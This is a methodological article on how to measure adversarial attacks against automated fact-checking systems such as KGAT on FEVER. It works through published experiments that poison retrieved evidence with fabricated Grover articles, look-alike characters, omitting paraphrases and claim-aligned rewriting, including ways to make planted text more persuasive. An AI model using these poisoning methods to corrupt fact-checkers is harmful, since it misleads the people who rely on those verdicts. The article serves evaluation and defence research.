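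They report that the systems retrieved Grover's text at a rate of 87% for documents and 65% for sentences, but they define neither denominator. The document rate is probably the share of claims for which the system found at least one fabricated document, since they explain a similar figure that way. The sentence rate cannot be attack recall. The development set had 995,829 fabricated paragraphs and 19,998 claims, or about 50 paragraphs per claim even if the claims labelled SUP are included, so with only five places, attack recall could not exceed about 10%. The 65% is more likely a poisoned share, which would fit a separate table that lists 62.5% "corrupt" sentences for KGAT's retriever and 50.1% for MLA's. Abdelnabi and Fritz compare their own attacks with this one on accuracy but give no recall for it.

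The next table shows accuracy (%) with the original evidence, with one fabricated sentence among those retrieved, with all the fabricated articles available, and with only the fabricated articles available.

| Evidence | KGAT, REF | KGAT, NEI | CorefBERT, REF | CorefBERT, NEI | MLA, REF | MLA, NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.50 | 69.01 | 74.03 | 72.07 | 78.71 | 73.13 |
| One fabricated sentence | 48.63 | 19.52 | 47.22 | 22.38 | 73.04 | 48.81 |
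| All fabricated articles added | 42.45 | 15.59 | 39.63 | 17.54 | 71.84 | 31.87 |
| Fabricated articles only | 31.47 | 15.38 | 27.09 | 15.26 | 29.76 | 28.33 |

One sentence caused most of the losses for KGAT and CorefBERT, including 24 of the 30 points KGAT lost on REF claims and 49 of the 53 it lost on NEI claims. These losses may be somewhat too high, because Grover copied the claim word for word in about 20% of cases, and the systems were wrong more often on those claims.

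The survey by Liu and colleagues cites this study as finding that NEI claims are especially vulnerable, although their evidence is contaminated at a similar rate to that of REF claims. The study supports this. With all the articles added, NEI claims lost 53 points under KGAT, 55 under CorefBERT and 41 under MLA, while REF claims lost 30, 34 and 7. Du and colleagues describe the contamination of the two groups as approximately the same, but show it only in histograms, without separate rates.

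Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the true evidence that competes with the false text for REF claims, which NEI claims lack. The last row of the table tests this explanation by showing results with the competing evidence removed. For MLA, the gap between the labels almost disappears, as expected if the explanation is right. For KGAT and CorefBERT, accuracy is still 12 to 16 points higher on REF claims than on NEI claims. They suggest that Grover's articles were less misleading for REF claims, or that the verifiers had learned facts about the people and things in these claims before seeing any evidence.

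The retriever accounts for part of MLA's apparent robustness. When Du and colleagues gave MLA's verifier the sentences chosen by KGAT's retriever, the share of corrupt sentences rose from 50.1% to 62.5%, and accuracy on REF claims fell from 71.84% to 23.42%. KGAT's own verifier scored 42.45% on the same sentences. The increase in corrupt sentences is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Du and colleagues suspect that each verifier had adapted during training to the kind of evidence its own retriever returns.

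In a second attack, Du and colleagues appended a sentence to existing Wikipedia articles. A paraphrase of the claim lowered KGAT's accuracy to 51.74% on REF claims and 22.70% on NEI claims. A garbled version of the claim, such as "Matt Coldplay's debut album was released in 202", hardly affected accuracy on REF claims (68.90%) but lowered it to 16.74% on NEI claims. A retrieved sentence can therefore reduce accuracy even when it doesn't state the claim the attacker wants the system to accept.

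They also added Grover's articles to two smaller datasets. On 300 claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims to be checked against the abstracts of papers, three systems' scores for labelling abstracts fell from 51.03% to 25.57%, from 58.04% to 37.46% and from 55.52% to 41.31%. On 271 refuted claims from CovidFact, a collection of claims about COVID-19 from Reddit, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.4%.

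The attack failed on SUP claims. Grover needed a counterclaim as the topic for each article. When Du and colleagues generated the counterclaims automatically, KGAT's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.5%, and with 100 handwritten counterclaims it rose from 92% to 93%. Some of the articles confirmed the original claim. For example, given the counterclaim that the singer Bessie Smith was a vegetarian, Grover generated an article about her singing.

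### From retrieval to a changed verdict

A researcher can combine retrieval and verdicts by looking only at claims for which the retriever returned altered evidence:

change rate after retrieval = claims with altered evidence retrieved and a changed verdict / claims with altered evidence retrieved

Suppose that under attack B the retriever returned both planted sentences for 940 claims, one for 20 and none for 40. It then returned 1,900 planted sentences, affecting 960 claims. If all 300 changed verdicts fall among these claims, 300/960, or 31%, of the affected claims changed verdict. For attack A, suppose the retriever returned both altered sentences for 200 claims, one for another 200 and none for 600. If 60 of the 300 changed verdicts fall among the 400 claims with altered evidence, the rate is 15%. The other 240 fall among the 600 claims for which the retriever returned no altered sentences,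 a rate of 40%. This second rate is more informative for a camouflaging attack, which aims to hide the evidence.

Neither rate proves that the altered text caused the changes. A planted sentence takes the place of another, so the verdict may change because the original is missing rather than because of the planted sentence's content. The claims may also have differed before any text was planted. Original evidence that closely matches a claim may both keep planted text out of the top five and make the verdict harder to change. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as more fabricated sentences were retrieved for a claim, but this comparison between claims has the same weakness. Zou and colleagues' test is better evidence of cause because they chose how many texts to plant, from one to five.

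Du and colleagues tested the effect of displacement directly. They replaced the fabricated sentences that KGAT had retrieved with random sentences from FEVER's Wikipedia text, so the verifier still lost the original evidence but received no false evidence. The loss of accuracy shrank from 30.05 to 6.63 points on REF claims and from 53.42 to 7.73 points on NEI claims. If the effects of losing the original evidence and receiving false evidence add up, the content of the fabricated sentences caused about 78% of the loss on REF claims and 86% on NEI claims. With only one sentence replaced, the loss shrank from 49.49 to 7.01 points on NEI claims and to 1.86 points on REF claims. The paper gives the original REF loss as 28.87 points in one place and 23.87 in another, and its accuracy figures match 23.87.

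The same experiments show that the poisoned share is not a reliable measure of damage either. When the verifier received ten sentences instead of five, with one fabricated in each case, the poisoned share halved from 20% to 10%. But the loss on REF claims only fell from 23.87 to 23.69 points, and the loss on NEI claims rose from 49.49 to 50.81. KGAT weights its sentences, so one that closely matches the claim can dominate the verdict however many others accompany it.

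Real news articles are a closer substitute for planted text than random sentences, most of which have nothing to do with the claim. Du and colleagues used keywords from the claims to collect 74 million documents through MediaCloud, a tool for searching online news. The system found at least one of these documents for 99% of claims, but it retrieved sentences from them for only 17%, against 65% for Grover's text. KGAT's accuracy over both labels fell from 70.76% to 67.10% with the news articles and to 29.02% with Grover's text. The lower retrieval rate explains part of this difference, but accuracy also fell less on claims for which every retrieved sentence came from the news.

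## What does the share of changed verdicts that become "not enough information" show?

Attack recall and the change rate after retrieval show whether altered text reached the verifier and whether the verdict then changed, but not what it changed to. The NEI share of changes measures this:

NEI share of changes = verdicts that changed to NEI / all verdicts that changed

In an invented example, attacks A and B each changed 300 verdicts. Attack A changed 270 of them (90%) to NEI, and attack B changed 15 (5%). A high share is consistent with camouflaging and a low share with planting.

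### The choice of denominator

Similar-sounding measures give very different numbers for the same two attacks.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changed verdicts that became NEI | 270/300 = 90% | 15/300 = 5% |
| Share of wrong verdicts after the attack that are NEI | 370/500 = 74% | 115/500 = 23% |
| Share of all verdicts that changed to NEI | 270/1,000 = 27% | 15/1,000 = 1.5% |

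In Abdelnabi and Fritz's results, the figure labelled "→ NEI" is the share of changed predictions that became NEI. Their description, "ratio of predictions that changed to NEI", could also mean a share of all predictions, but their results for lexical variation, an attack that replaces words in the evidence with near-synonyms, rule this out. After this attack, KGAT still gave the correct verdict on 68.9% of SUP claims and 65.4% of REF claims, so at most 31.1% and 34.6% of the verdicts could be NEI, yet the reported figure is 73.6%. A September 2022 version of the paper confirms this reading by adding "out of all changes" to the table's caption.

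The caption doesn't specify whether "all changes" includes changes from one wrong verdict to another, though read literally it does. Before any attack, KGAT was wrong on 11.0% of SUP claims and 28.8% of REF claims. Such a change would occur if KGAT had labeled a SUP claim as REF and then switched to NEI under attack.

For a strong attack, counting all changed verdicts instead of only changes from correct verdicts makes little difference to the share. If attack A also turned 60 of the 100 opposite verdicts into NEI, its share would rise from 270/300 (90%) to 330/360 (92%). The difference can be much larger for a weak attack. Suppose one changes only 30 correct verdicts, 15 of them to NEI, and turns the same 60 opposite verdicts into NEI. Its share is 15/30 (50%) if only changes from correct verdicts count and 75/90 (83%) if all changes count. Researchers should state which changes they include.

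### Share and size

The NEI share of changes gives no indication of how many verdicts changed. An attack that changes ten verdicts and turns nine of them into NEI has the same 90% share as attack A, which turned 270 into NEI. Multiplying the share by the fraction of verdicts that changed gives the size of the effect:

fraction of all verdicts that changed to NEI = NEI share of changes × fraction of verdicts that changed

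Attack A changes 0.90 × 0.30, or 27%, of all verdicts to "not enough information". For the attack that changes ten of 1,000 verdicts, the figure is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. An attack with a higher share can also cause fewer abstentions. For example, 90% of 100 changed verdicts is 90, while 60% of 300 is 180.

Abdelnabi and Fritz's results table lists accuracy and the NEI share but not the fraction of verdicts that changed. The drop in accuracy gives a minimum for that fraction, since a correct verdict that becomes wrong has changed. Lexical variation lowered accuracy by 20.1 points on SUP claims and 5.8 points on REF claims. FEVER's development set has equal numbers of both, so at least 13% of the verdicts changed, and at least 0.736 × 13%, or between 9% and 10% of all verdicts, became NEI. The true figure could be higher, because a verdict that changes from wrong to correct cancels out one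 that changes from correct to wrong in the accuracy figure. Papers should therefore print either the fraction of verdicts that changed next to the NEI share, or the transition table, from which readers can calculate both.

Lexical variation also shows that the share measures an attack's result, not its aim. The attack program chose word replacements that pushed the attacker's own verifier towards the opposite verdict, from SUP to REF or from REF to SUP. But many of the edits damaged the text. For instance, a sentence about a former governor became "Richards was the second daughters governors du Texas". Almost three quarters of the changed verdicts became NEI, and Abdelnabi and Fritz classify the attack as camouflaging.

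### The chance level

A SUP or REF verdict can change either to NEI or to the opposite verdict. If both were equally likely, half of the changes would be to NEI, so 50% is the simplest reference level for judging whether a share is high or low.

This level is too high for a test set in which some verdicts were NEI before the attack, because these can only change to SUP or REF. If q is the fraction of changed verdicts that started as NEI, the reference becomes

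reference level = 50% × (1 − q)

Suppose the test set for attack A also includes 500 NEI claims. The system judges 400 of them correctly, and the attack changes 100 of those 400 verdicts to SUP. The NEI share falls from 270/300 (90%) to 270/400 (67.5%), although the results for the SUP and REF claims are unchanged. The reference level also falls, from 50% to 37.5%.

Abdelnabi and Fritz report one share for REF and NEI claims together for "supporting generation", an attack that writes new sentences in favour of the claim. The basic form of this attack lowered KGAT's accuracy by 10.0 points on REF claims and 11.9 points on NEI claims. If these losses reflect the number of changed verdicts, more than half of those verdicts had been NEI and so could not become NEI, which puts the reference level at about 23%. The share therefore cannot be compared with that of an attack on REF claims alone. Leaving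 out verdicts that were NEI before the attack avoids this problem.

### How readily the verifier returns NEI

Verifiers differ in how often they return NEI when the evidence is insufficient, which also shifts the reference level. Training alone can cause this difference, as Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) found in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, using claims from SciFact. They trained the same language model, DeBERTa, several times and varied only the kind of evidence paired with the NEI examples. They then tested each version on 54 examples whose evidence was related to the claim but, according to human annotators, did not settle it, so the correct verdict was always NEI.

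The table gives the verdicts of four versions. Its last two columns are calculated from these rates and are not results of the study. They show what the NEI share would be if an attack hid the evidence completely, leaving the verifier with only related but insufficient text, and the verdict rates were the same as on the test examples. For a SUP claim, a SUP verdict is not a change, so the share is NEI / (NEI + REF). For a REF claim, it is NEI / (NEI + SUP).

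| Evidence in the NEI training examples | NEI | SUP | REF | Implied share, SUP claims | Implied share, REF claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient passages that share many words with the claim | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% | 81% | 83% |
| Sentences from a cited paper that don't decide the claim | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 73% | 90% |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% | 51% | 27% |
| Undecisive sentences from predictable positions | 0% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 0% | 0% |

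An equally successful camouflaging attack could therefore have an NEI share anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how the verifier learned the NEI label. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 54 examples were not SUP or REF claims whose evidence an attacker had removed. But it shows that the share can be low because the verifier hardly ever predicts NEI, and that NEI shares can't be safely compared across verifiers without a reference level for each.

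Training on a mixture of all the kinds of evidence reduced the differences but did not remove them. Newer models can have the same problem. Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, recognised insufficient evidence well without further training, but largely lost this ability after they trained it on NEI examples that contained only a fixed marker for missing evidence.

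The verifier trained on unrelated passages also has a much lower implied share for REF claims than for SUP claims, because it tends to mistake related text for support. In *DialFact* (2021), a benchmark for checking claims made in conversation, a model called Aug-WoW confused NEI with REF more often than any other pair of verdicts. Under attack, such a model might show the opposite pattern, changing from REF to NEI more easily than from SUP to NEI. Reporting separate NEI shares for SUP and REF claims would reveal these differences, which a pooled share would hide.

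### NEI verdicts without an attack

Some systems return NEI even when they have all the evidence they need. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a language-model fact-checker on 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. In one test, the simplest version, which searches only once, answered NEI on 34 claims that annotators had labelled SUP or REF. For 33 of them, the model had received a complete set of gold evidence. The model itself abstained in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, it gave a decisive verdict, but the program that checks its replies replaced the verdict with NEI.

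This program accepts a SUP or REF verdict only if the rest of the model's reply is consistent with it. For example, the model must have rated at least one passage as supporting the claim (for SUP) or refuting it (for REF), with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but gave the verdict "supported". The program found no supporting passage in the reply, so it changed the verdict to NEI.

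In a system with such rules, an attack could raise the NEI share without hiding any evidence, just by making the model's replies inconsistent. Planting could also raise it, because the model can return a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence", which Pavlíček and colleagues count as NEI on FEVER claims. If a planted sentence contradicts an original that is still in place, the model may return that verdict, and the result would look like camouflaging.

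Pavlíček and colleagues also found that the same request could receive different verdicts when they repeated it, so some of the verdicts that change after an attack would have changed anyway. Researchers can estimate how many by running the system twice without an attack. Suppose 40 verdicts differ between those two runs, 30 of them changing to "not enough information" (NEI), and 140 verdicts change after an attack, 80 of them to NEI. The raw NEI share is 80/140, or 57%. Subtracting the changes that occurred without an attack leaves 100 changes, 50 of them to NEI, or 50%. This correction is approximate because the attack may affect some of the same unstable verdicts.

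Abdelnabi and Fritz faced a related problem when they tested whether their attacks still worked on reworded claims, because rewording can change a verdict by itself. They therefore kept only claims that received the same verdict in both wordings before the attack. After all exclusions, 70% of the data remained. For the six attacks they tested on these claims, the NEI shares for the original and new wordings were within about two percentage points of each other. Rewording therefore has little effect on the share, at least for claims whose verdicts don't change from rewording alone.

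### Deleting the evidence as a control

A more direct way to find a reference level is to delete the gold evidence and see how the verdicts change. Abdelnabi and Fritz did this with KGAT on the 150 SUP claims for which they had written counterclaims. Then, still without the gold evidence, they added sentences that GPT-2 had generated in support of the counterclaims. These sentences should contradict the original claims.

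| Evidence | Accuracy | NEI share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.3% | – |
| Gold evidence deleted | 42.0% | 86.4% |
| Gold evidence deleted, generated sentences added | 52.6% | 38.4% |

When evidence was deleted, most of the changed verdicts became NEI, as one would expect, but nearly 14% became REF, although nobody had added any false evidence. So for this verifier and these SUP claims, a camouflaging attack with an NEI share in the mid-eighties turns changed verdicts into NEI about as often as deletion does. After deletion, 42.0% of all the claims still received SUP. Some usable evidence probably remained, because annotators had not recorded all of it, and the verifier may also have accepted related text as support.

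When the generated sentences were added, accuracy rose by more than ten points and the NEI share fell by more than half. Some of the generated sentences contradicted the claim as intended, which changed verdicts from NEI to REF. Others accidentally supported the claim, which changed verdicts back to SUP. Both effects reduced the number of NEI verdicts, but only the return to SUP raised accuracy.

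The accidental support came from flawed counterclaims. For the claim "Jack Falahee is a person who acts", the counterclaim was "Jack Falahee is a singer". A person can be both, and the generated sentence called him "an American actor and singer", which confirms the original claim. GPT-2 also sometimes generated text that agreed with the original claim when the counterclaim contained a negation.

Counting the claims shows how misleading the rise in accuracy is. Of the 150 verdicts, 137 were correct with the original evidence and 63 after the deletion, a loss of 74. About 64 of those 74 became NEI and 10 became REF. With the generated sentences added, 79 verdicts were correct, a loss of 58 compared with the original evidence. If 38.4% of those 58 became NEI, that is about 22, and the other 36 or so became REF. The system was right more often than after the deletion, but it declared more than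 three times as many true claims false.

KGAT was harder to mislead when the gold evidence stayed in place. For the correct claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, the retriever returned five sentences, three of which were generated and named Columbia Pictures instead, but the probability of SUP only fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that such models look for any sentence that agrees with the claim and give little weight to sentences that contradict it. If so, changing a verdict from REF to SUP is easier than changing it from SUP to REF. A reference level of 50% would then be too low for SUP claims and too high for REF claims.

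### Uncertainty in small samples

The precision of the NEI share depends on how many verdicts changed, not on how many claims were tested. The deletion test used 150 claims, but its NEI share of 86.4% is a share of only about 74 changed verdicts. The figure of 74 is inferred from the two accuracies and assumes that no verdict changed from wrong to correct or from one wrong verdict to another.

The published figures fit this assumption. A count of 64 out of 74 is 86.49%, which becomes 86.4% when truncated rather than rounded. Abdelnabi and Fritz seem to have truncated their figures, because they report an accuracy of 52.6%, and 79 out of 150 is 52.67%. After the deletion, 87 verdicts were wrong, but no whole number out of 87 gives 86.4%, which supports using 74 as the denominator.

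A suitable 95% confidence interval for a share is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share, n the number of changed verdicts and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 64/74 and n = 74, the interval runs from about 77% to 92%. The share after deletion is therefore clearly above 50%, but we could not show that it differs from a share of 80% or 90% after a camouflaging attack.

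The 38.4% share is harder to convert into a count, because no whole number out of 58 gives that percentage. Some changes must have cancelled each other out in the accuracy figures or involved verdicts that were wrong both times. The smallest number of changes that fits is 65, of which 25 became NEI, which gives an interval of about 28% to 51%. That interval is far below the one for deletion alone, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall in the NEI share.

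With ten changes, nine of them to NEI, the confidence interval for the share is about 60% to 98%. For attack A, with 270 out of 300, it is 86% to 93%. Lexical variation changed at least 1,700 verdicts on FEVER's development set, so the sampling error in its 73.6% share is only about two points either way. With that many changes, the verifier's general tendency to return NEI is a much larger source of uncertainty than sampling error.

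A successful planting attack may turn no verdicts at all into NEI. The usual textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), then gives an interval of zero width, as if the true share were certainly zero. The exact upper limit for zero cases out of n is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

Qiu and colleagues trained a verifier on a fixed marker for missing evidence. It returned NEI for none of the 54 test examples, so the upper limit for its true NEI rate is 6.6%. The limit would be the same for an attack that changed 54 verdicts and turned none into NEI. If the attack changed only ten verdicts, again with none becoming NEI, the limit would be 31%.

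## What do the three measures show together?

Abdelnabi and Fritz expected planting attacks to have higher attack recall and a lower NEI share of changes than camouflaging attacks. Their main experiment confirmed this for all fifteen attacks for which they measured both figures. In the nine camouflaging attacks, the retriever returned 17% to 61% of the altered sentences, and 69% to 90% of the changed verdicts became NEI. In the six planting attacks, it returned 70% to 99% of the altered sentences, and 2% to 11% of the changed verdicts became NEI.

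Abdelnabi and Fritz ran these attacks on FEVER's development set against KGAT with a BERT verifier. The camouflaging attacks replaced up to five sentences per claim, while the planting attacks added two sentences and left the original evidence in place. The table gives the results for seven attacks in per cent. A dash means the attack did not target claims with that label.

| Attack | Attack recall | NEI share of changes | Accuracy, SUP | Accuracy, REF | Accuracy, NEI |
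|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 89.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| **Camouflaging** | | | | | |
| Lexical variation | 42.1 | 73.6 | 68.9 | 65.4 | – |
| Contextualized replace | 30.3 | 69.3 | 50.7 | 59.7 | – |
| Look-alike characters | 55.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 | 50.3 | – |
| Omitting paraphrase | 54.4 | 83.8 | 51.0 | 54.3 | – |
| Omitting generate | 30.9 | 87.9 | 29.9 | 46.8 | – |
| **Planting** | | | | | |
| Claim-aligned rewriting | 95.2 | 4.4 | – | 51.2 | – |
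| Supporting generation | 70.1 | 11.4 | – | 61.2 | 60.5 |

Like lexical variation, "contextualized replace" swaps words, but it uses a language model to find substitutes that suit the rest of the sentence. "Omitting paraphrase" generates 20 paraphrases of a sentence and keeps the one the attacker's retriever ranks lowest for the claim. For the false claim that Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers, it removed his real name from a sentence, leaving "Murda Beatz is a hip hop record producer from Fort Erie, Ontario." "Omitting generate" works similarly but writes a new sentence on the same topic.

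Claim-aligned rewriting blanks out the words in an evidence sentence that matter most to the claim and has a language model fill the gaps so that the sentence agrees with the claim. For example, it changed "Spanish-language" to "English-language" in a sentence describing the network Telemundo. Supporting generation starts from the claim alone.

In this experiment, the NEI share distinguished camouflaging attacks from planting attacks more clearly than attack recall did. The highest recall of any camouflaging attack was 60.5% and the lowest of any planting attack was 70.1%, a gap of about ten points. The corresponding gap in the NEI share was 58 points.

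### Look-alike characters and rewriting compared

KGAT had almost the same accuracy on REF claims under the look-alike character and claim-aligned rewriting attacks, but attack recall and the NEI share differed greatly. The retriever returned 55.2% of the sentences altered with look-alike characters and 95.2% of the rewritten ones. The NEI share was 83.6% with look-alike characters and 4.4% with rewriting.

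These NEI shares cover different claims, because the look-alike characters also affected SUP claims and the rewriting attack did not. But a rough calculation shows the gap is also large on REF claims alone. For every 100 claims of each label, KGAT gave 49.4 fewer correct SUP verdicts and 20.9 fewer correct REF verdicts under the look-alike attack, a total of 70.3. If no other verdicts changed, 83.6% of those 70.3 verdicts, or 58.8, became NEI. Even if these included all 49.4 SUP verdicts, the remaining 9.4 must have been REF verdicts. So at least 45% of the changed REF verdicts became NEI, compared with 4.4% under the rewriting attack.

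The calculation also shows that SUP claims accounted for about 70% of the lost verdicts. All the camouflaging attacks harmed SUP claims more than REF claims, so their pooled NEI shares mostly describe SUP claims. REF claims may have been harmed less because a verifier can recognise some false claims from their wording. Liu and colleagues describe efforts to correct verifiers trained on FEVER, where phrases such as "did not" are correlated with particular labels. A verifier that has learned such a correlation may keep returning REF after the evidence is gone.

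### How many verdicts became NEI

Lexical variation and "omitting generate" have fairly similar NEI shares, 73.6% and 87.9%, but very different effects. By the minimum estimate, lexical variation turned about 9.5% of all verdicts into NEI. The same estimate for "omitting generate" multiplies its average loss of accuracy on SUP and REF claims by its NEI share:

(59.1 + 24.4) / 2 × 0.879 ≈ 36.7 points

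"Omitting generate" therefore turned more than one verdict in three into NEI.

### Evidence that the verifier receives but cannot use

Look-alike characters lowered average accuracy by 35 points, while lexical variation lowered it by only 13, even though the retriever returned more of the sentences altered with look-alike characters (55.2%, against 42.1% for lexical variation). If camouflaging worked only by keeping evidence away from the verifier, the attack with lower recall would have done more damage.

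This probably happened because the verifier could not recognize the altered words. A language model such as BERT divides text into units from a fixed vocabulary. A look-alike letter from another alphabet is often missing from that vocabulary, so the model receives an "unknown" marker or the wrong fragments instead of the word. The attack program placed these letters where they most reduced the probability of the correct verdict, often in names and main verbs. The rest of the sentence could still match the claim well enough for the retriever to select it. A near-synonym may be clumsy, but it is still a word the verifier can recognize.

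Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested a version that used the retriever to choose which characters to change, with the aim of lowering each sentence's rank.

| Look-alike characters chosen with | Maximum changes per sentence | Accuracy, SUP | Accuracy, REF | Attack recall | NEI share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's verifier | 5 | 39.6% | 50.3% | 55.2% | 83.6% |
| Retriever | 5 | 62.3% | 60.5% | 31.5% | 88.9% |
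| Retriever | 12 | 25.9% | 42.6% | 16.5% | 90.1% |

With five changes per sentence, the retriever-guided version hid more of the altered sentences but did about half as much damage. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that the retriever gives weight to words that the claim and the sentence share, even words with little meaning, such as "is". Changing these words lowers a sentence's rank without removing the fact. With twelve changes, the attack could alter the important words too, and it was the strongest camouflaging attack in the experiment.

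The versions may differ in recall partly because of which sentences they altered. Of the top five sentences, the verifier-guided version altered only those that had led the attacker's verifier to the correct verdict, while the retriever-guided version altered all five. Sentences that lead to the correct verdict are probably more relevant on average, so the retriever may still rank them highly after some alteration.

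"Omitting paraphrase" has nearly the same recall and NEI share as the look-alike characters (54.4% and 83.8%), but it removes the fact from the page, whereas look-alike characters leave it visible to human readers. The measures can't distinguish these two cases because they describe the effect on the software. Some of the paraphrases also failed to remove the fact. For the claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released *Soul Food*, the chosen paraphrase still named the company as the film's distributor. Retrieving such a sentence raises attack recall but doesn't harm the verdict.

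"Contextualized replace" has the lowest NEI share of the nine camouflaging attacks, although the retriever returned only 30.3% of the sentences it altered. Its substitutions sometimes produced a new false statement instead of removing the original statement. The original evidence for one claim described James VI and I as "a major advocate of a single parliament for England and Scotland". The altered version called him "a broad activist of a single legislature for Britain and Ireland". A verifier could treat this as contradicting the claim and return REF. Other substitutions broke up a name, which is more likely to lead to NEI.

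### Better planted sentences

Planting attacks can also become more effective without the planted sentences reaching the verifier more often. Abdelnabi and Fritz improved their attacks by generating many candidate sentences and selecting either the one the attacker's verifier rated most likely to produce SUP or the one the attacker's retriever ranked highest for the claim.

| Attack | Selection | Accuracy, REF | Attack recall | NEI share of changes |
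|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-aligned rewriting | None | 51.2% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Claim-aligned rewriting | By verifier | 38.4% | 94.4% | 1.8% |
| Claim-aligned rewriting, retriever-guided | None | 53.8% | 86.4% | 4.9% |
| Claim-aligned rewriting, retriever-guided | By retriever | 43.7% | 99.1% | 1.8% |
| Supporting generation | None | 61.2% | 70.1% | 11.4% |
| Supporting generation | By verifier | 42.0% | 85.7% | 3.8% |

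Using the verifier to select sentences lowered accuracy under claim-aligned rewriting by a further 12.8 points, even though recall fell slightly, so the attack's improvement must have come from the content of the sentences. Using the retriever to select them raised recall to 99.1%, but that attack did less damage than the one with 94.4% recall. Once the retriever returns nearly all the planted text, attack recall can't show which of two attacks is more persuasive.

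For supporting generation, recall and damage rose together, and the share of "not enough information" verdicts fell from 11.4% to 3.8%. Presumably, the unselected sentences were more often irrelevant, so some displaced useful evidence without supporting the claim.

None of the three measures reflects whether a planted sentence would look plausible to a person. Supporting generation became more effective when its language model had less training data. KGAT's average accuracy on REF and NEI claims was about 37% when the language model was trained on all the data, but 25.1% when it was trained on 10%. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that the model trained on less data wrote simpler sentences that supported the claim more directly. A planted sentence that just repeated the claim would probably have high recall, a low NEI share and a large effect on accuracy, but a human editor could easily spot it.

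To compare plausibility, they measured the distance in meaning between claims and evidence. The average distance was 0.87 for real evidence, 0.79 for the sentences generated with all the training data, 0.75 for those generated with 10% of it, and 0.57 for the articles that Du and colleagues had produced with Grover. Grover's articles were thus much closer to restatements of the claim.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

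To find out which attacks need the power to replace evidence, Abdelnabi and Fritz also added the altered sentences beside the originals.

| Attack | Accuracy, SUP: replaced | Accuracy, SUP: added | Accuracy, REF: replaced | Accuracy, REF: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 39.7% | 88.3% | 50.3% | 70.6% |
| Contextualized replace | 50.7% | 88.8% | 59.8% | 70.3% |
| Omitting paraphrase | 51.0% | 88.8% | 54.3% | 71.0% |
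| Claim-aligned rewriting | – | – | 49.2% | 51.2% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 89.0% on SUP claims and 71.2% on REF claims. Adding camouflaged text lowered each figure by less than one point. The effect of claim-aligned rewriting was only two points smaller when the original text remained. Both results fit the interpretation of the NEI shares that camouflaging depends on the original text being absent, while planting depends on the false text being present.

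However, the test gives only accuracy. The published NEI shares for planting come from attacks that only add text. A planting attack that also overwrites the original evidence might have a different share, because the verifier would no longer receive the evidence against the claim.

Altering or adding one sentence of evidence was often enough for an attack to work. When the attacker could alter only the highest-ranked sentence, look-alike characters lowered average accuracy from 80.1% to 53.7%, compared with 45.0% when they could alter five. Adding one rewritten sentence to the evidence lowered accuracy on REF claims to 44%. Abdelnabi and Fritz relate this partly to FEVER, where many claims have very little gold evidence.

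### Reworded claims

Abdelnabi and Fritz's test on reworded claims shows whether the results depend on the exact wording the attacker used when preparing the text. For example, "Charles Manson has been proven innocent of all crimes" became "Charles Manson has not been proven guilty of any crimes."

On the reworded claims, the two groups of attacks still differed widely, with an NEI share between 87% and 94% for three camouflaging attacks and about 2% for three planting attacks. The choice of claims affected the share more than the rewording did. Because the test left out claims whose verdict changed from rewording alone, the share for "omitting paraphrase" was 88.8% with the original wording, five percentage points higher than in the main experiment.

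Accuracy changed more, and in opposite directions for the two labels. Under the look-alike characters, rewording raised accuracy on SUP claims from 41.1% to 44.8% and lowered it on REF claims from 51.6% to 46.6%, leaving the average almost unchanged. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not report attack recall for the reworded claims, so the test doesn't show whether the retriever returned the altered text as often as before.

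### Other retrievers and verifiers

Attacks did almost as much damage when the attacker's retriever differed from the defender's as when both used the same one. With look-alike characters, average accuracy was 47% when the attacker used an older kind of retriever and 45% when the retrievers matched. Differences of a few points need caution because Abdelnabi and Fritz report accuracies of 51.0% and 54.3% for "omitting paraphrase" in their main results but 55.5% and 56.1% in the comparison of retrievers, apparently for the same setting, and do not explain the difference.

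They also tried the attacks, without adapting them, on three other verifiers. CorefBERT is a version of the system whose BERT model was trained to better handle references such as "he" or "the band". The other two use RoBERTa, a larger language model with a different vocabulary. The table shows how many points of accuracy each system lost on SUP claims.

| Attack | KGAT (BERT) | CorefBERT | KGAT (RoBERTa) | CorefRoBERTa |
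|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical variation | 20.1 | 19.8 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| Look-alike characters, 5 changes | 49.4 | 47.6 | 30.9 | 27.1 |
| Omitting paraphrase | 38.0 | 36.8 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| Omitting generate | 59.1 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 60.6 |

The two omitting attacks did about the same damage to all four systems, as expected if the fact is no longer in the text. The look-alike characters did much less damage to the RoBERTa systems. If all four systems used the separate BERT retriever in KGAT's design, they received the same sentences, and the difference comes from how well each verifier could read them. This supports the idea that look-alike characters work largely by making retrieved evidence unreadable. With up to twelve changes per sentence, the RoBERTa systems also lost 40 points or more.

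Planting also transferred to the four systems. Claim-aligned rewriting, apparently in the version with selection, lowered their scores on REF claims by 30 to 36 points.

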